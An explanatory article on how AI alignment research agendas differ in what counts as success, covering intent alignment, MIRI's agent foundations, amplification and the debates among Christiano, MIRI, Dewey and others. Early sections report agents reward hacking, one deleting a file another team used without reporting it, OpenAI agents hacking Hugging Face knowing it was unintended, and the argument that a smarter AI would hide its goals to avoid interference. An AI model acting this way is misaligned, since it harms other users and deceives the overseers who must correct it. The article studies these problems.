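# Unclear success criteria in disputes between AI alignment research agendas

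## What success can mean in alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. The worry behind it dates back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a goal should make sure it is the one they actually want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern problem to this warning.

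Since about 2014, researchers have proposed several very different research agendas, each with its own statement of the problem, methods and account of how the work would reduce risk. Researchers have also argued, sometimes for years, about which agendas are worth pursuing, quite often without having agreed on what a successful result would be. The missing agreement may have caused some of these arguments but not others, and telling which requires a few definitions and a test.

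### The alignment problem

Current AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) provide small examples of the problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one from tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. An agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Rates vary a lot between models. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

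AI agents can act against people's intentions without misunderstanding them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, the agents had recognized that no one intended the attack, and one of them wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Fear of far more capable systems drives much of the field. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sets out the usual argument that an AI that is smarter than people and has different goals from theirs has a reason to hide those goals until nobody can interfere. Writers call the outcome AI takeover or loss of control, and most of them mean this when they speak of catastrophe.

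In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) gives a deliberately narrow account of what solving alignment would mean. He proposes that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property now called intent alignment. He compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, because they had the right motive and were only misinformed. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the opposite case, an AI that wants the long run to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

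Christiano accepts that, under this definition, an aligned AI might try to build another aligned AI and build an unaligned one by mistake. Complete success on intent alignment is therefore compatible with catastrophe. He keeps the definition narrow anyway because the problems it leaves out seem to him much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also calls it "extremely imprecise" because it is unclear what it means for an AI to try to do something, and even less clear what "what the operator wants" refers to.

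Jha and colleagues separate three ideals that are all called alignment: doing tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and avoiding takeover. The same work can help avoid harm to society while making takeover harder to avoid. For example, getting a language model to state fewer falsehoods reduces misinformation, but it may also make the model more competent in general. A researcher worried about takeover could count that as a loss unless specific countermeasures come with it. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and Jha and colleagues list it as a question for future experiments.

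### Four research agendas

Neel Nanda's draft guide, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, briefly describes the goals of the main agendas. Nanda has since marked the guide as extremely out of date, but these descriptions are still usable.

Agent foundations is research on the mathematical theory of reasoning and goal-directed agents, done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The case for it is close to what Nanda calls de-confusion. Its proponents argue that people do not yet know what they mean by words like "intelligence" and "values", so work that relies on those words is unreliable, and researchers should clarify the concepts first.

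Amplification starts with a weak system that people have reason to trust, such as one that imitates a human assistant. A person splits harder problems into pieces and uses many copies of the system to solve them. A new model that takes less compute to run then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. Each repetition of this cycle should produce a more capable system, and proponents hope that every new system will remain as trustworthy as the first.

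In reward learning, an AI uses people's behaviour or feedback to work out what they want, whereas the standard approach gives it a fixed goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell advocates a version in which the machine's task is to serve people's goals, but it starts out uncertain what they are.

Debate trains two AIs to argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, possibly a human. If the debaters are evenly matched and true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the honest answer should win even on questions the judge could not settle alone.

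If all four agendas succeeded completely, agent foundations would yield a theory, and the other three would yield ways of training a model. It would still be unclear what the resulting AI needs to be safe enough for, and whether it meets that standard.

### Five ways in which goals differ

A success criterion is the condition under which a piece of alignment work counts as achieving its purpose. Criteria can differ in at least five respects. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* includes most of these in a longer list of standards.

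People may have different systems in mind when they talk about success. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, writes that his aim at the AI company Anthropic is a model that does alignment research as well as his team and that the team trusts more than itself. This model can then work on aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which he says is not his job to do directly. A researcher who wants one method that works at every level of ability would consider the same model, with the same test results, only half finished.

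Definitions of success also differ in how much confidence they require. Some people want a guarantee, an argument or proof that a method works in every case covered by its stated assumptions. How achievable that is depends on how much the assumptions cover. Großmann collects results from computer science on the general case. One is that, for AI architectures powerful enough to run any computation, no algorithm can decide across all possible inputs whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property. He adds that these are worst-case results, which leave room for checking restricted systems. Other people accept good odds, but they still need a threshold for what counts as good enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment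 down to 7%. People who accept that estimate could still disagree about whether a 7% risk counts as success.

Success can also mean keeping the alignment tax low, a demand called competitiveness. The tax is the extra money, time or lost performance that an aligned AI involves compared with an unaligned one. markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and doing without AI's benefits. Between these extremes, whether a tax is acceptable depends on who else has to bear it. A method that doubles the cost of training could be perfectly good if governments can make every developer use it, but close to useless if one rival can skip it.

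Criteria for success can differ in how long safety must last. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI calls for AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can finish once and for all. He sees safety as a continuing task, like any other form of risk control, because human values change, partly under the influence of AI itself, and so do the settings in which AI operates. This disagreement affects how people judge stopgaps, methods meant to lower risk for a limited time or a limited range of systems. Someone with Großmann's view would regard a good stopgap as the ordinary form of success, while someone waiting for a final solution would think it at best gives researchers more time to find one.

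Finally, success criteria differ in what the AI must be able to do. An AI that stays switched off is safe, so any sensible criterion has to require some usefulness, but people require very different amounts. Leike needs the AI to be a competent researcher. Someone else might want it to cure diseases or run a company unsupervised. Another person might be satisfied with a technique that keeps a model safe only while it is limited to mathematics.

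These demands can occur in any combination. For example, a researcher can require near-certainty about next year's models without requiring anything about later ones.

### A test for disputes

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, both think that a method would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 8%. Ana concludes that the method works because she wanted the risk halved, while Ben concludes that it doesn't because he wanted the risk below 1%. Since they hold the same beliefs about the method and differ only in their targets, no experiment on it will resolve their disagreement.

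Cleo and Dev both want the risk below 10%. Cleo estimates that the method leaves a risk of 8%, and Dev estimates 18%. Like Ana and Ben, they disagree about whether it "works", and their argument might sound much the same. But Cleo and Dev disagree about facts, so evidence could in principle settle their dispute.

The two disputes differ in whether agreeing on a criterion would settle them. It would settle Ana and Ben's, but Cleo and Dev already share a criterion and still disagree.

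In real disputes, the two sides usually differ in both their criteria and their estimates, and whether they still disagree under a shared criterion can depend on whose they adopt. Suppose Emil wants the risk below 10% and estimates it at 8%, while Fay wants it below 1% and estimates it at 18%. If both adopt Emil's criterion, they still disagree about whether the method succeeds, since 8% passes and 18% fails. If both adopt Fay's, they agree that it fails, even though their estimates still differ. The test should therefore be run twice, once with each side's criterion.

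| Pair | Criterion | Estimated remaining risk | Does the dispute survive a shared criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana / Ben | halved (10% or less) / below 1% | 8% / 8% | No, under either one |
| Cleo / Dev | below 10% / below 10% | 8% / 18% | Yes |
| Emil / Fay | below 10% / below 1% | 8% / 18% | Yes under Emil's, no under Fay's |

If the dispute disappears both times, it was about goals. If it survives both times, it is about facts, and if it survives only once, it is partly about each.

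The test is easiest to apply when people state their estimate and their standard separately, as Buck Shlegeris did in *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* (2023). Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had given a talk on his favourite plan for aligning very powerful AI, and later regretted having sounded too relaxed about it. He put the chance of a takeover at something like 10–20% if AI companies followed a plan of this kind and deployed such AI within ten years, and he called it totally unacceptable for them to impose that much risk unilaterally. Because he stated the estimate and the verdict separately, readers can tell which one a critic disputes. A critic could accept the estimate but reject the verdict, for example because every available alternative looks worse, or could share his standard but think the true figure is 2%.

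### When goals rest on beliefs

The test assumes that people can swap criteria without changing their beliefs, which they often can't. Ben may insist on 1% because he believes that humanity gets only one attempt. Ana may settle for halving the risk because she expects the next generation of AI to help remove the rest. If asked to adopt Ana's criterion, Ben will reasonably answer that it only makes sense if her forecast is right.

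Leike's target, for example, rests on his belief that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing, since alignment research is their own field. One reader commented under the essay that closely related models would make the same subtle errors of judgement throughout the research, with no independent group of scientists to catch them. Anyone convinced by this would have much less reason to share Leike's target.

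So the test should also ask why each side holds its criterion. If the reason is a belief that the other side rejects, the dispute is indirectly about facts. Jha and colleagues argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other ideals first must do so because they find takeover implausible. This doesn't follow, because a person could think takeover fairly likely and still work on discrimination by today's systems, out of a stronger sense of duty to people whom AI is already harming. Some differences do come down to values. For example, a better forecast would not settle how much risk a company may impose on everyone else without asking.

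### Unproductive disputes

A long disagreement can be healthy if the positions in it change. A dispute is unproductive when people repeat the same objections after the other side has answered them, when no test would satisfy both sides, and when neither side can say what would change its mind.

Unclear criteria can make an argument go in circles. Ana keeps pointing to the drop from 20% to 8%, Ben keeps pointing to the 8%, and each wonders why the other won't listen. But Cleo and Dev could get just as stuck while sharing a clear criterion. The AI whose risk they are estimating may not exist yet, and they may disagree about whether experiments on today's models provide any evidence about it. An argument that goes in circles is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the people in it wanted different things.

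## Agent foundations: what a theory of agency was supposed to deliver

Researchers argued for years about agent foundations, and much of the dispute was over what the research was for. MIRI gave several answers, and its critics were often unsure which one to address.

### MIRI's technical agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they see three challenges in building one: making it pursue its goals reliably, specifying good goals, and getting it to cooperate when its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. Reliability offered the most problems that researchers could start on immediately. They call this work highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and most of the later argument was about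 it.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing a system is not enough. They cite an experiment from 2002 in which two researchers had an evolutionary algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It couldn't have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant. A system smarter than people would find stranger tricks, so Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding as well as tests. This would include a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and a precise explanation of why the system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until someone designs such a system, but researchers can work on the statement now.

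Soares and Fallenstein compare the task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it can explain what a practical shortcut approximates, and therefore why anyone should trust it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable theory of general intelligence, to serve as a standard for judging practical designs without having to be a design itself.

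The researchers also did not want to solve everything in advance. Early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the research if people could trust them enough, so the theory only had to cover what people needed to build a minimal reliable system. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) covered four topics: how an agent can model a world that contains the agent, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about agents smarter than itself, and logical uncertainty.

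### An example: logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein introduce logical uncertainty with a box that contains a complicated machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory works well for someone who is unsure where the ball will come out because they don't know which machine is in the box. But the theory also assumes that reasoners see every logical consequence of their beliefs, which real reasoners don't, so it treats anyone who knows the machine as knowing where the ball will come out.

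Suppose a simpler machine sends the ball left if 8,051 is prime and right if it isn't, with this rule printed on the lid. About one in nine numbers of this size is prime, so a person who hasn't yet done any arithmetic might put the chance of "left" at 11%. Noticing that the number is odd doubles the estimate to 22%. Finding that it isn't divisible by 3 raises the estimate to 33%, and ruling out 5 raises it to 42%. Then the person finds that 83 times 97 is 8,051, and the estimate drops to zero.

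Every change came from thinking, without any new information about the box. For a while, the person reasonably gave a 42% probability to something logically impossible. Standard probability theory requires that probability to be zero from the start, but this requirement does not help someone who has not yet found the factors.

A theory of logical uncertainty would give general rules for such estimates, including when there is no convenient fact like the frequency of primes to rely on. Soares and Fallenstein divide the problem into keeping the probabilities consistent and choosing where they start. For consistency, an ideal reasoner would spread its belief over all the complete and consistent ways of labelling every sentence true or false. A limited reasoner can't fully check consistency, but it can keep any labelling that looks consistent so far and discard it after finding a contradiction,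 as with the factor 83 here. For the starting probabilities, Marcus Hutter and colleagues described an attractive set in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer program could even approximate it.

In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a procedure whose probabilities become increasingly coherent as it runs, although it needs enormous computing power. Anyone who wanted a mathematical account of logical uncertainty could call this a success, but it was at most a beginning for an engineer who wanted something to put into an AI or to check one with.

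### Where Christiano and MIRI parted

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who then worked at MIRI, tried to describe the institute's long disagreement with Paul Christiano. She used "the MIRI view" to mean roughly what Soares, Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had in common. She set aside the two research programmes and listed the intuitions behind them, because she thought people could more easily agree on how compelling an intuition is. Soares confirmed that her list for MIRI resembled his own main reasons.

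Both sides agreed that advanced AI was dangerous and that quick fixes would not be enough. They shared four intuitions. Two, from the usual argument about takeover, are that highly intelligent agents can have silly goals and that they will by default gather resources and deceive their operators. The other two are that maximizing almost any simple objective gives a weird result that people would hate, and that patching one failure leaves the underlying problem in place and leads to new failures.

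One intuition behind agent foundations is that when a subject seems hopelessly confusing, there may be a simple principle that nobody has found yet. Taylor's example is minimax, the rule of choosing the move in a game that leaves you best off if your opponent replies as well as possible. Somebody could in principle have discovered it by watching their own thoughts while playing. If an AI approximates an idealized procedure like this, people can explain its actions, because it does what an idealized person would do, for the same reasons. Training a neural network to predict mathematical facts does not provide such an explanation. The network may learn to handle logical uncertainty very well without its trainers understanding logical uncertainty any better. Taylor wrote that it is strange to think an AI is aligned if nobody can explain why it does what it does.

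Christiano's experience of technical research leads him to think that most problems either have a solution or have a good reason for not having one, so researchers should aim for a very good solution until they find a fundamental obstruction. He also thinks alignment researchers are unlikely to invent better AI than everybody else, because they are a small minority in the field. They should therefore look for a way to turn whatever works into an equally capable aligned system. If gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) made an AI competent, it should make the aligned version competent too.

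He also suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, as biology is, and the success of deep learning supported this view. Finally, he hoped that an AI could serve people's immediate, narrow wishes without a full account of human values. In that case, researchers might never need to solve the puzzles about decision theory. Taylor thought MIRI was wary of this approach because the idea of narrow wishes was vague, and the same puzzles might return when someone tried to make it precise.

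The two lists reflect different goals as well as different beliefs. Christiano wanted a method that would work for whatever kind of AI people built, whereas MIRI needed only one kind that it could understand. Taylor thought that if Christiano's approach was doomed, it was probably because finding a single good AI could be far easier than converting arbitrary ones.

Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory the MIRI agenda draws on, described another difference in goals in a comment on Taylor's account. Christiano wanted aligned AI to match unaligned AI, while MIRI wanted aligned AI to beat it, to stop unaligned systems from improving themselves out of control. Dai thought both were too optimistic. He argued that an AI that serves complex human values will be more complicated than one that doesn't, and he expected this to make it harder to design, maintain and secure.

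Dai also thought both sides underestimated how much help people would need to work out what they really value. Part of his disagreement with MIRI on this point turned out to rest on MIRI's earlier goal of building an AI that would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. By about 2016, MIRI's leaders preferred a more limited AI for what they came to call a pivotal act, a single use of AI that ends the danger from other developers' unaligned systems. People would then have plenty of time to work out the philosophy. When reminded of this, Dai replied that if this was the plan, he possibly disagreed with MIRI much less than he had thought. He added that he didn't think Yudkowsky had ever written down why he changed his mind.

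### Dewey's critique and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI despite strong reservations about its research. His *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) describes highly reliable agent design (HRAD) as an attempt to give a complete and principled account of the basics of reasoning and decision-making. Ideally, the parts of this account would combine into a full description, ignoring efficiency, of an AI that pursues some goal in the world.

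He reconstructs the case for it in four steps. First, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Second, without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, people will make many mistakes when designing it. Third, even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. Fourth, researchers should therefore develop that account first. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed version, including in conversations with MIRI, but none of the other versions seemed to capture MIRI's views very well.

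Dewey agreed with much of this, including most of MIRI's complaints about existing theories. His main doubt was whether the result would apply to real systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete description of this kind to fix an AI system or avoid a problem in its design. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and as far as he could see, nobody had been able to apply it to real AI either. He also noted that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about HRAD, though several took other MIRI ideas seriously. This lack of enthusiasm is weaker evidence than the lack of precedents, as Dewey partly recognized, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was very good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

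Because of these doubts, Dewey put the chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI at 20%, if little other alignment research took place. But he expected other research too, and was especially hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If that worked, HRAD would have little left to contribute, so he lowered his estimate to about 10%. He still thought this was enough to justify funding some of the work, because so few other people would do it.

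In his reply, Soares called Dewey's four steps a decent summary, but he reworded the claim about mistakes. He meant that some choices which look small early on make a system extremely hard to align later, not that every minor flaw would be catastrophic. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character rather than store its length. That choice still causes security holes. Soares also said that an advanced AI's code could be worth running without being free of bugs or proved safe. (Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" likewise disclaims any demand for proof.) Soares thought that a design with a serious flaw would most likely just not work.

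Soares hoped the theory would produce results that were useful as Bayesian probability is in machine learning, where it helps researchers see why a method works. He did not expect each theorem to prevent a particular kind of accident. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and because a broad understanding of how an AI reasons should help people direct that reasoning.

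That is a much looser standard than a complete description of an ideal agent. Dewey had thought about something like it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful inspiration, and he thought logical uncertainty could be useful in the same way, but he considered this a far weaker case than the one MIRI was making. Soares couldn't tell whether he and Dewey had miscommunicated about what a "basic insight" was or disagreed about how useful such insights are.

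Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticize because he was already writing code for it, and that many of its problems would also arise in MIRI's programme. Logical induction, for instance, has reliability problems like those of machine learning.

### Less confusion, or a precise theory

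Issa Rice later collected the proposed standards in Issawiki's *List of success criteria for HRAD work*, which has 17 entries, many of them overlapping. One of the modest criteria is that HRAD's ideas usefully inspire people who build AI. A more demanding one is that HRAD helps programmers predict or fix problems in early advanced systems. Another requires that people use the results directly to build an AI. A researcher could meet the first of these three standards within a year and never get close to meeting the last.

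In *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), Rice reduces the main arguments to a few cases, two of which he thinks MIRI's researchers hold. In one, the goal is deconfusion, which should make people better at avoiding and recognizing safety problems even if they never find an exact theory. In the other, the goal is a theory of rational agency precise enough to build an agent from the ground up. Rice calls a theory precise if people can reliably build at least two further layers of reasoning on it, as they can with much of physics. With an imprecise theory, such as most of psychology, they can reliably build one at most.

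Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented that both cases sounded approximately right to him. Rice also describes a more ambitious goal, a theory that predicts how any agent will behave, including a black box that somebody else trained. Critics sometimes attribute this goal to MIRI, but Bensinger thought it was unachievable in the period when it would matter. The researcher John Wentworth said he was working towards it and expected to succeed.

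Whether an objection applies depends on which case the critic has in mind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) matches the published objections to the cases. The case for a precise theory is vulnerable to Christiano's suspicion that good reasoning is messy and to Dewey's worry that such a theory would take too many resources to apply. Neither objection counts against the case for deconfusion, since people can become less confused about something messy, as biologists have many times.

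The researcher Rohin Shah argued that an imprecise theory of rationality is too many steps removed from real AI, because people would have to apply it to machine learning and then apply the result to some future system. This is a serious objection to the deconfusion case, but anyone who expects a precise theory can ignore it. Shah also argued that MIRI's theories would always be imprecise. Together, the two claims count against both cases, but neither is enough alone.

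| Objection | Case for deconfusion | Case for a precise theory |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning is too messy for a precise theory | Stands | Fails |
| A precise theory would cost too much to apply | Stands | Fails |
| An imprecise theory is too remote from real AI | Fails | Stands |
| Other research will make AI safe without HRAD | Fails | Fails |

Rice writes the argument for making HRAD the top priority as a formula: A and (B or (C and D) or E). A is the claim that research on aligning machine learning is not promising. B is that even an imprecise theory would help. C is that researchers can find a precise theory, D is that it would help, and E is that they can find a theory that predicts any agent. Refuting C removes only one of three routes to the conclusion, but refuting A blocks all three. In that case HRAD might still be worth some effort, as Dewey thought it was, but it would not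 be the top priority.

Critics often didn't know which of the lettered positions they were attacking. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had been sceptical of MIRI's approach, commented under Rice's essay that he had criticized HRAD a couple of times and only later realized that its researchers didn't rely on what he was attacking. He pointed out that when nobody has laid out a position clearly, a critic has to work out what it is before rebutting it.

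### Is rationality like momentum?

In 2018 Ngo proposed the best-known candidate for a difference of belief that might explain these disputes. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism's body, genes and surroundings. Ngo called the attitude that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness "realism about rationality". People with this attitude tend to expect an ideal decision theory and a simple theory of intelligence, so agent foundations will look natural to them. Ngo did not share the attitude, and he traced much of his scepticism about the research to that.

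If he was right, the dispute was about what kind of thing intelligence is, which is a factual question. But Demski, by then one of MIRI's agent foundations researchers, denied that his views depended on the answer. He thought rationality was probably closer to fitness, and that this made little difference, because biologists can't write down a formula for fitness but still have good reason to want the theory of evolution. A critic in the same discussion replied that someone who needs to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one rather than begin with evolution.

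When questioned, Demski agreed that researchers could learn more about ideal agents, and he partly agreed that this would help people build AI they understood better. He did not agree that it would happen in time to affect real systems. He worked on agent foundations anyway, mostly because he thought the current ways of building AI were close to hopeless, which is claim A in Rice's formula.

Ngo's question bears directly on claim C, so it matters to anyone whose hopes depend on a precise theory. But it can't be the source of the whole dispute, because one of the main defenders of the research shares the sceptic's answer. Issawiki's *Something like realism about rationality* begins the name of the debate with "something like" because the participants don't agree on what they disagree about.

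### What became of the agenda

MIRI began a different line of research in 2017, but Soares wrote in 2020 that this research had largely failed. Agent foundations continued at MIRI on a smaller scale until 2024. By then the institute was putting its effort into persuading governments to halt the development of frontier AI, and *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the institute was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team. One reader of the newsletter was puzzled that an organization that wants a pause would drop the research it would presumably use the extra time for.

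Opinions about the results still depend on the standard used. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. This may well be true, and it would make HRAD a success as deconfusion, but it doesn't mean that anyone has used the ideas to make an AI safer.

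Other organizations have taken up the research. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy runs CoRAL, a group that works on the theory of agents. According to *ALTER Israel 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), her work has funding until about the end of 2027 from Open Philanthropy and two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research funder ARIA. Resolution, a research organization formerly called Sequent, has also recruited for agent foundations. Ngo recounts in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution offered him a post in the field and then withdrew the offer because of his political opinions.

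Ngo now supports agent foundations. In *What just happened?* (2026), he grants that Christiano correctly forecast that people would get much closer to building AI with general human-level abilities without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. This leaves little time to build a different kind of AI from a precise theory. But Ngo thinks that MIRI and Christiano both made the mistake of treating an understanding of intelligence as valuable mainly for building an aligned AI from scratch, when it could also help align neural networks that others have built without it.

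In the discussion of an earlier essay in the same series, he also said he no longer expected intelligence to be too complicated for a simple theory. He argued that physics had also looked too complicated for simple laws before Newton. An early contributor to the mathematics of agent foundations loved the subject but disagreed with him about its usefulness, seeing little connection between it and the AI that companies are now developing.

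### Applying the test

Christiano's criterion requires a method that makes whatever AI people build both aligned and competitive. If MIRI had adopted it, its researchers would still have doubted that amplification could meet it, for reasons Yudkowsky explained at length in 2018, and Christiano would still have pointed out that nobody had found a fundamental obstruction. MIRI's criterion requires only one well-understood AI that can end the danger from the others. If Christiano had adopted that criterion, he would still have expected an AI built from theory to fall behind, because good reasoning is messy and safety researchers are few. They would have disagreed under either criterion, so by this test the dispute was about facts.

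Christiano and MIRI also chose different criteria because they held different beliefs about what researchers could achieve. Christiano insisted on competitiveness because he didn't expect safety researchers to build better AI than everyone else. MIRI was content with a single understandable system because it doubted that anyone could align an arbitrary system.

The result is more mixed for Dewey and Soares. Under Dewey's standard, a complete description that engineers can apply to early advanced AI, the two might not have disagreed much. Dewey said he wasn't sure how far MIRI's estimate of HRAD's applicability differed from his. Under Soares's looser standard, Dewey would probably have given a figure higher than 20%, given what he had heard about AIXI as an inspiration. So a good part of their disagreement about whether HRAD would succeed came from using different standards. But they would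 still have disagreed about whether it should come first, because Dewey, unlike MIRI, expected other research to make up for a lack of progress in HRAD.

Ngo came close to running this test on himself. In 2020, having seen Rice's cases, he accepted deconfusion as the goal but thought mathematics and logic were a poor way to reach it, and wanted more cognitive science. By 2026 he had come to support the mathematical work and had also concluded that mainstream alignment research had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

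## Amplification: Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2018

Amplification was Christiano's candidate for a competitive method. In March 2018 Yudkowsky explained why he expected it to fail, and Christiano added a reply to each objection within the text. MIRI published the combined text as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. It suits the test well because both men gave numbers and each named some things that would change his mind.

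### How a weak model becomes a stronger one

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which isn't enough if the question is about an unfamiliar branch of physics. But if the person can hand out up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each, the copies can do 25 hours of thinking in total. If every copy has 100 assistants too, the second layer adds up to 2,500 hours. Ought, a nonprofit that studied the idea experimentally, uses "factored cognition" to mean breaking hard thinking into many small tasks that people can do without knowing the overall purpose.

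Nobody has such copies, so a model has to stand in for them. The exact procedure comes from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They call the person H and the model X, and they write Amplify(H, X) for H working with several copies of X. Four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question and asks X a series of smaller questions. After seeing the answers, H writes an answer to the original question.
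2. Because human time is expensive, a second model studies records of this work and learns to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
3. The second model takes over H's role and works through many more questions with copies of X.
4. X trains on the resulting questions and answers, and learns to give straight away an answer that used to take a team.

The fourth process is distillation. At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X can learn to answer only the questions that H finds easy. Once X can answer those, H can use it to help answer slightly harder ones, which X learns to answer next.

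One of the test problems shows how this can work without being given the correct answers. The model receives a table that sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and has to work out where a number ends up after, for example, 20 jumps. H asks X where 10 jumps lead, and then where 10 more jumps lead from there. If σ(x) is the number one jump from x, then σ²⁰(x) = σ¹⁰(σ¹⁰(x)), so H can compute 20 jumps using a model that can compute 10. After training on H's answers, X can compute 20 jumps in one step, and H can then use it to compute 40.

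On five puzzles of this kind, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits up questions, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the "human" in these experiments was a short hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary in OpenAI's announcement and expected later versions to use feedback from actual people.

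### The induction

The puzzles tested only whether amplification makes a model more capable. The argument that the model stays aligned has the form of a mathematical induction. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known summary of the plan in 2018, used a personal assistant as her example. The first model, A₀, learns to imitate a human assistant. It is no cleverer than the human, but it is faster and people can run many copies. H gives one copy the client's calendar, another the budget and a third the lunch order, and gets much more done than before. The next model learns to imitate H together with all these copies, and the cycle repeats:

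Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

A₀ should be aligned because it does what H would do. If Aₙ is aligned, then H working with copies of Aₙ should be aligned too, since everyone on the team is trying to help. A model that faithfully imitates the team should then be aligned as well. Every Aₙ would therefore be aligned, however capable the models become.

For this to work, amplification and distillation must never introduce new aims. At least some people must also be able to keep improving without limit by delegating. Cotra said that nobody had fully specified either procedure and that both relied on capabilities that did not yet exist.

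"Aligned" here has Christiano's narrow meaning, and in this plan an aligned system is one with a settled habit of being helpful and keeping people in control. Wei Dai explained that this is attractive because the habit may be easier to learn than values, and small errors in it may do less damage. He added that this advantage might turn out to be illusory.

Another critic objected to the phrase "preserve alignment". A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send, but it might not be if somebody gave it that power. So Aₙ₊₁ has to be safe on larger tasks, with more options open to it, as well as on the tasks Aₙ was doing. The induction as people usually state it doesn't cover the larger tasks.

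Christiano's main reason for confidence was that the steps are small. He had told Yudkowsky in 2017 that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. The overseer is then never far behind the system it oversees. Yudkowsky's 2018 objections are mostly reasons to think that this induction fails at the first step or a later one.

### Aligned parts and the whole

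Yudkowsky's first objection starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The room as a whole handles Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand it and so, Yudkowsky adds, can't use the room to order the food they like. In the same way, a thousand kind people who each carry out one step of a computation can't make the result kind if none of them knows what the computation is for.

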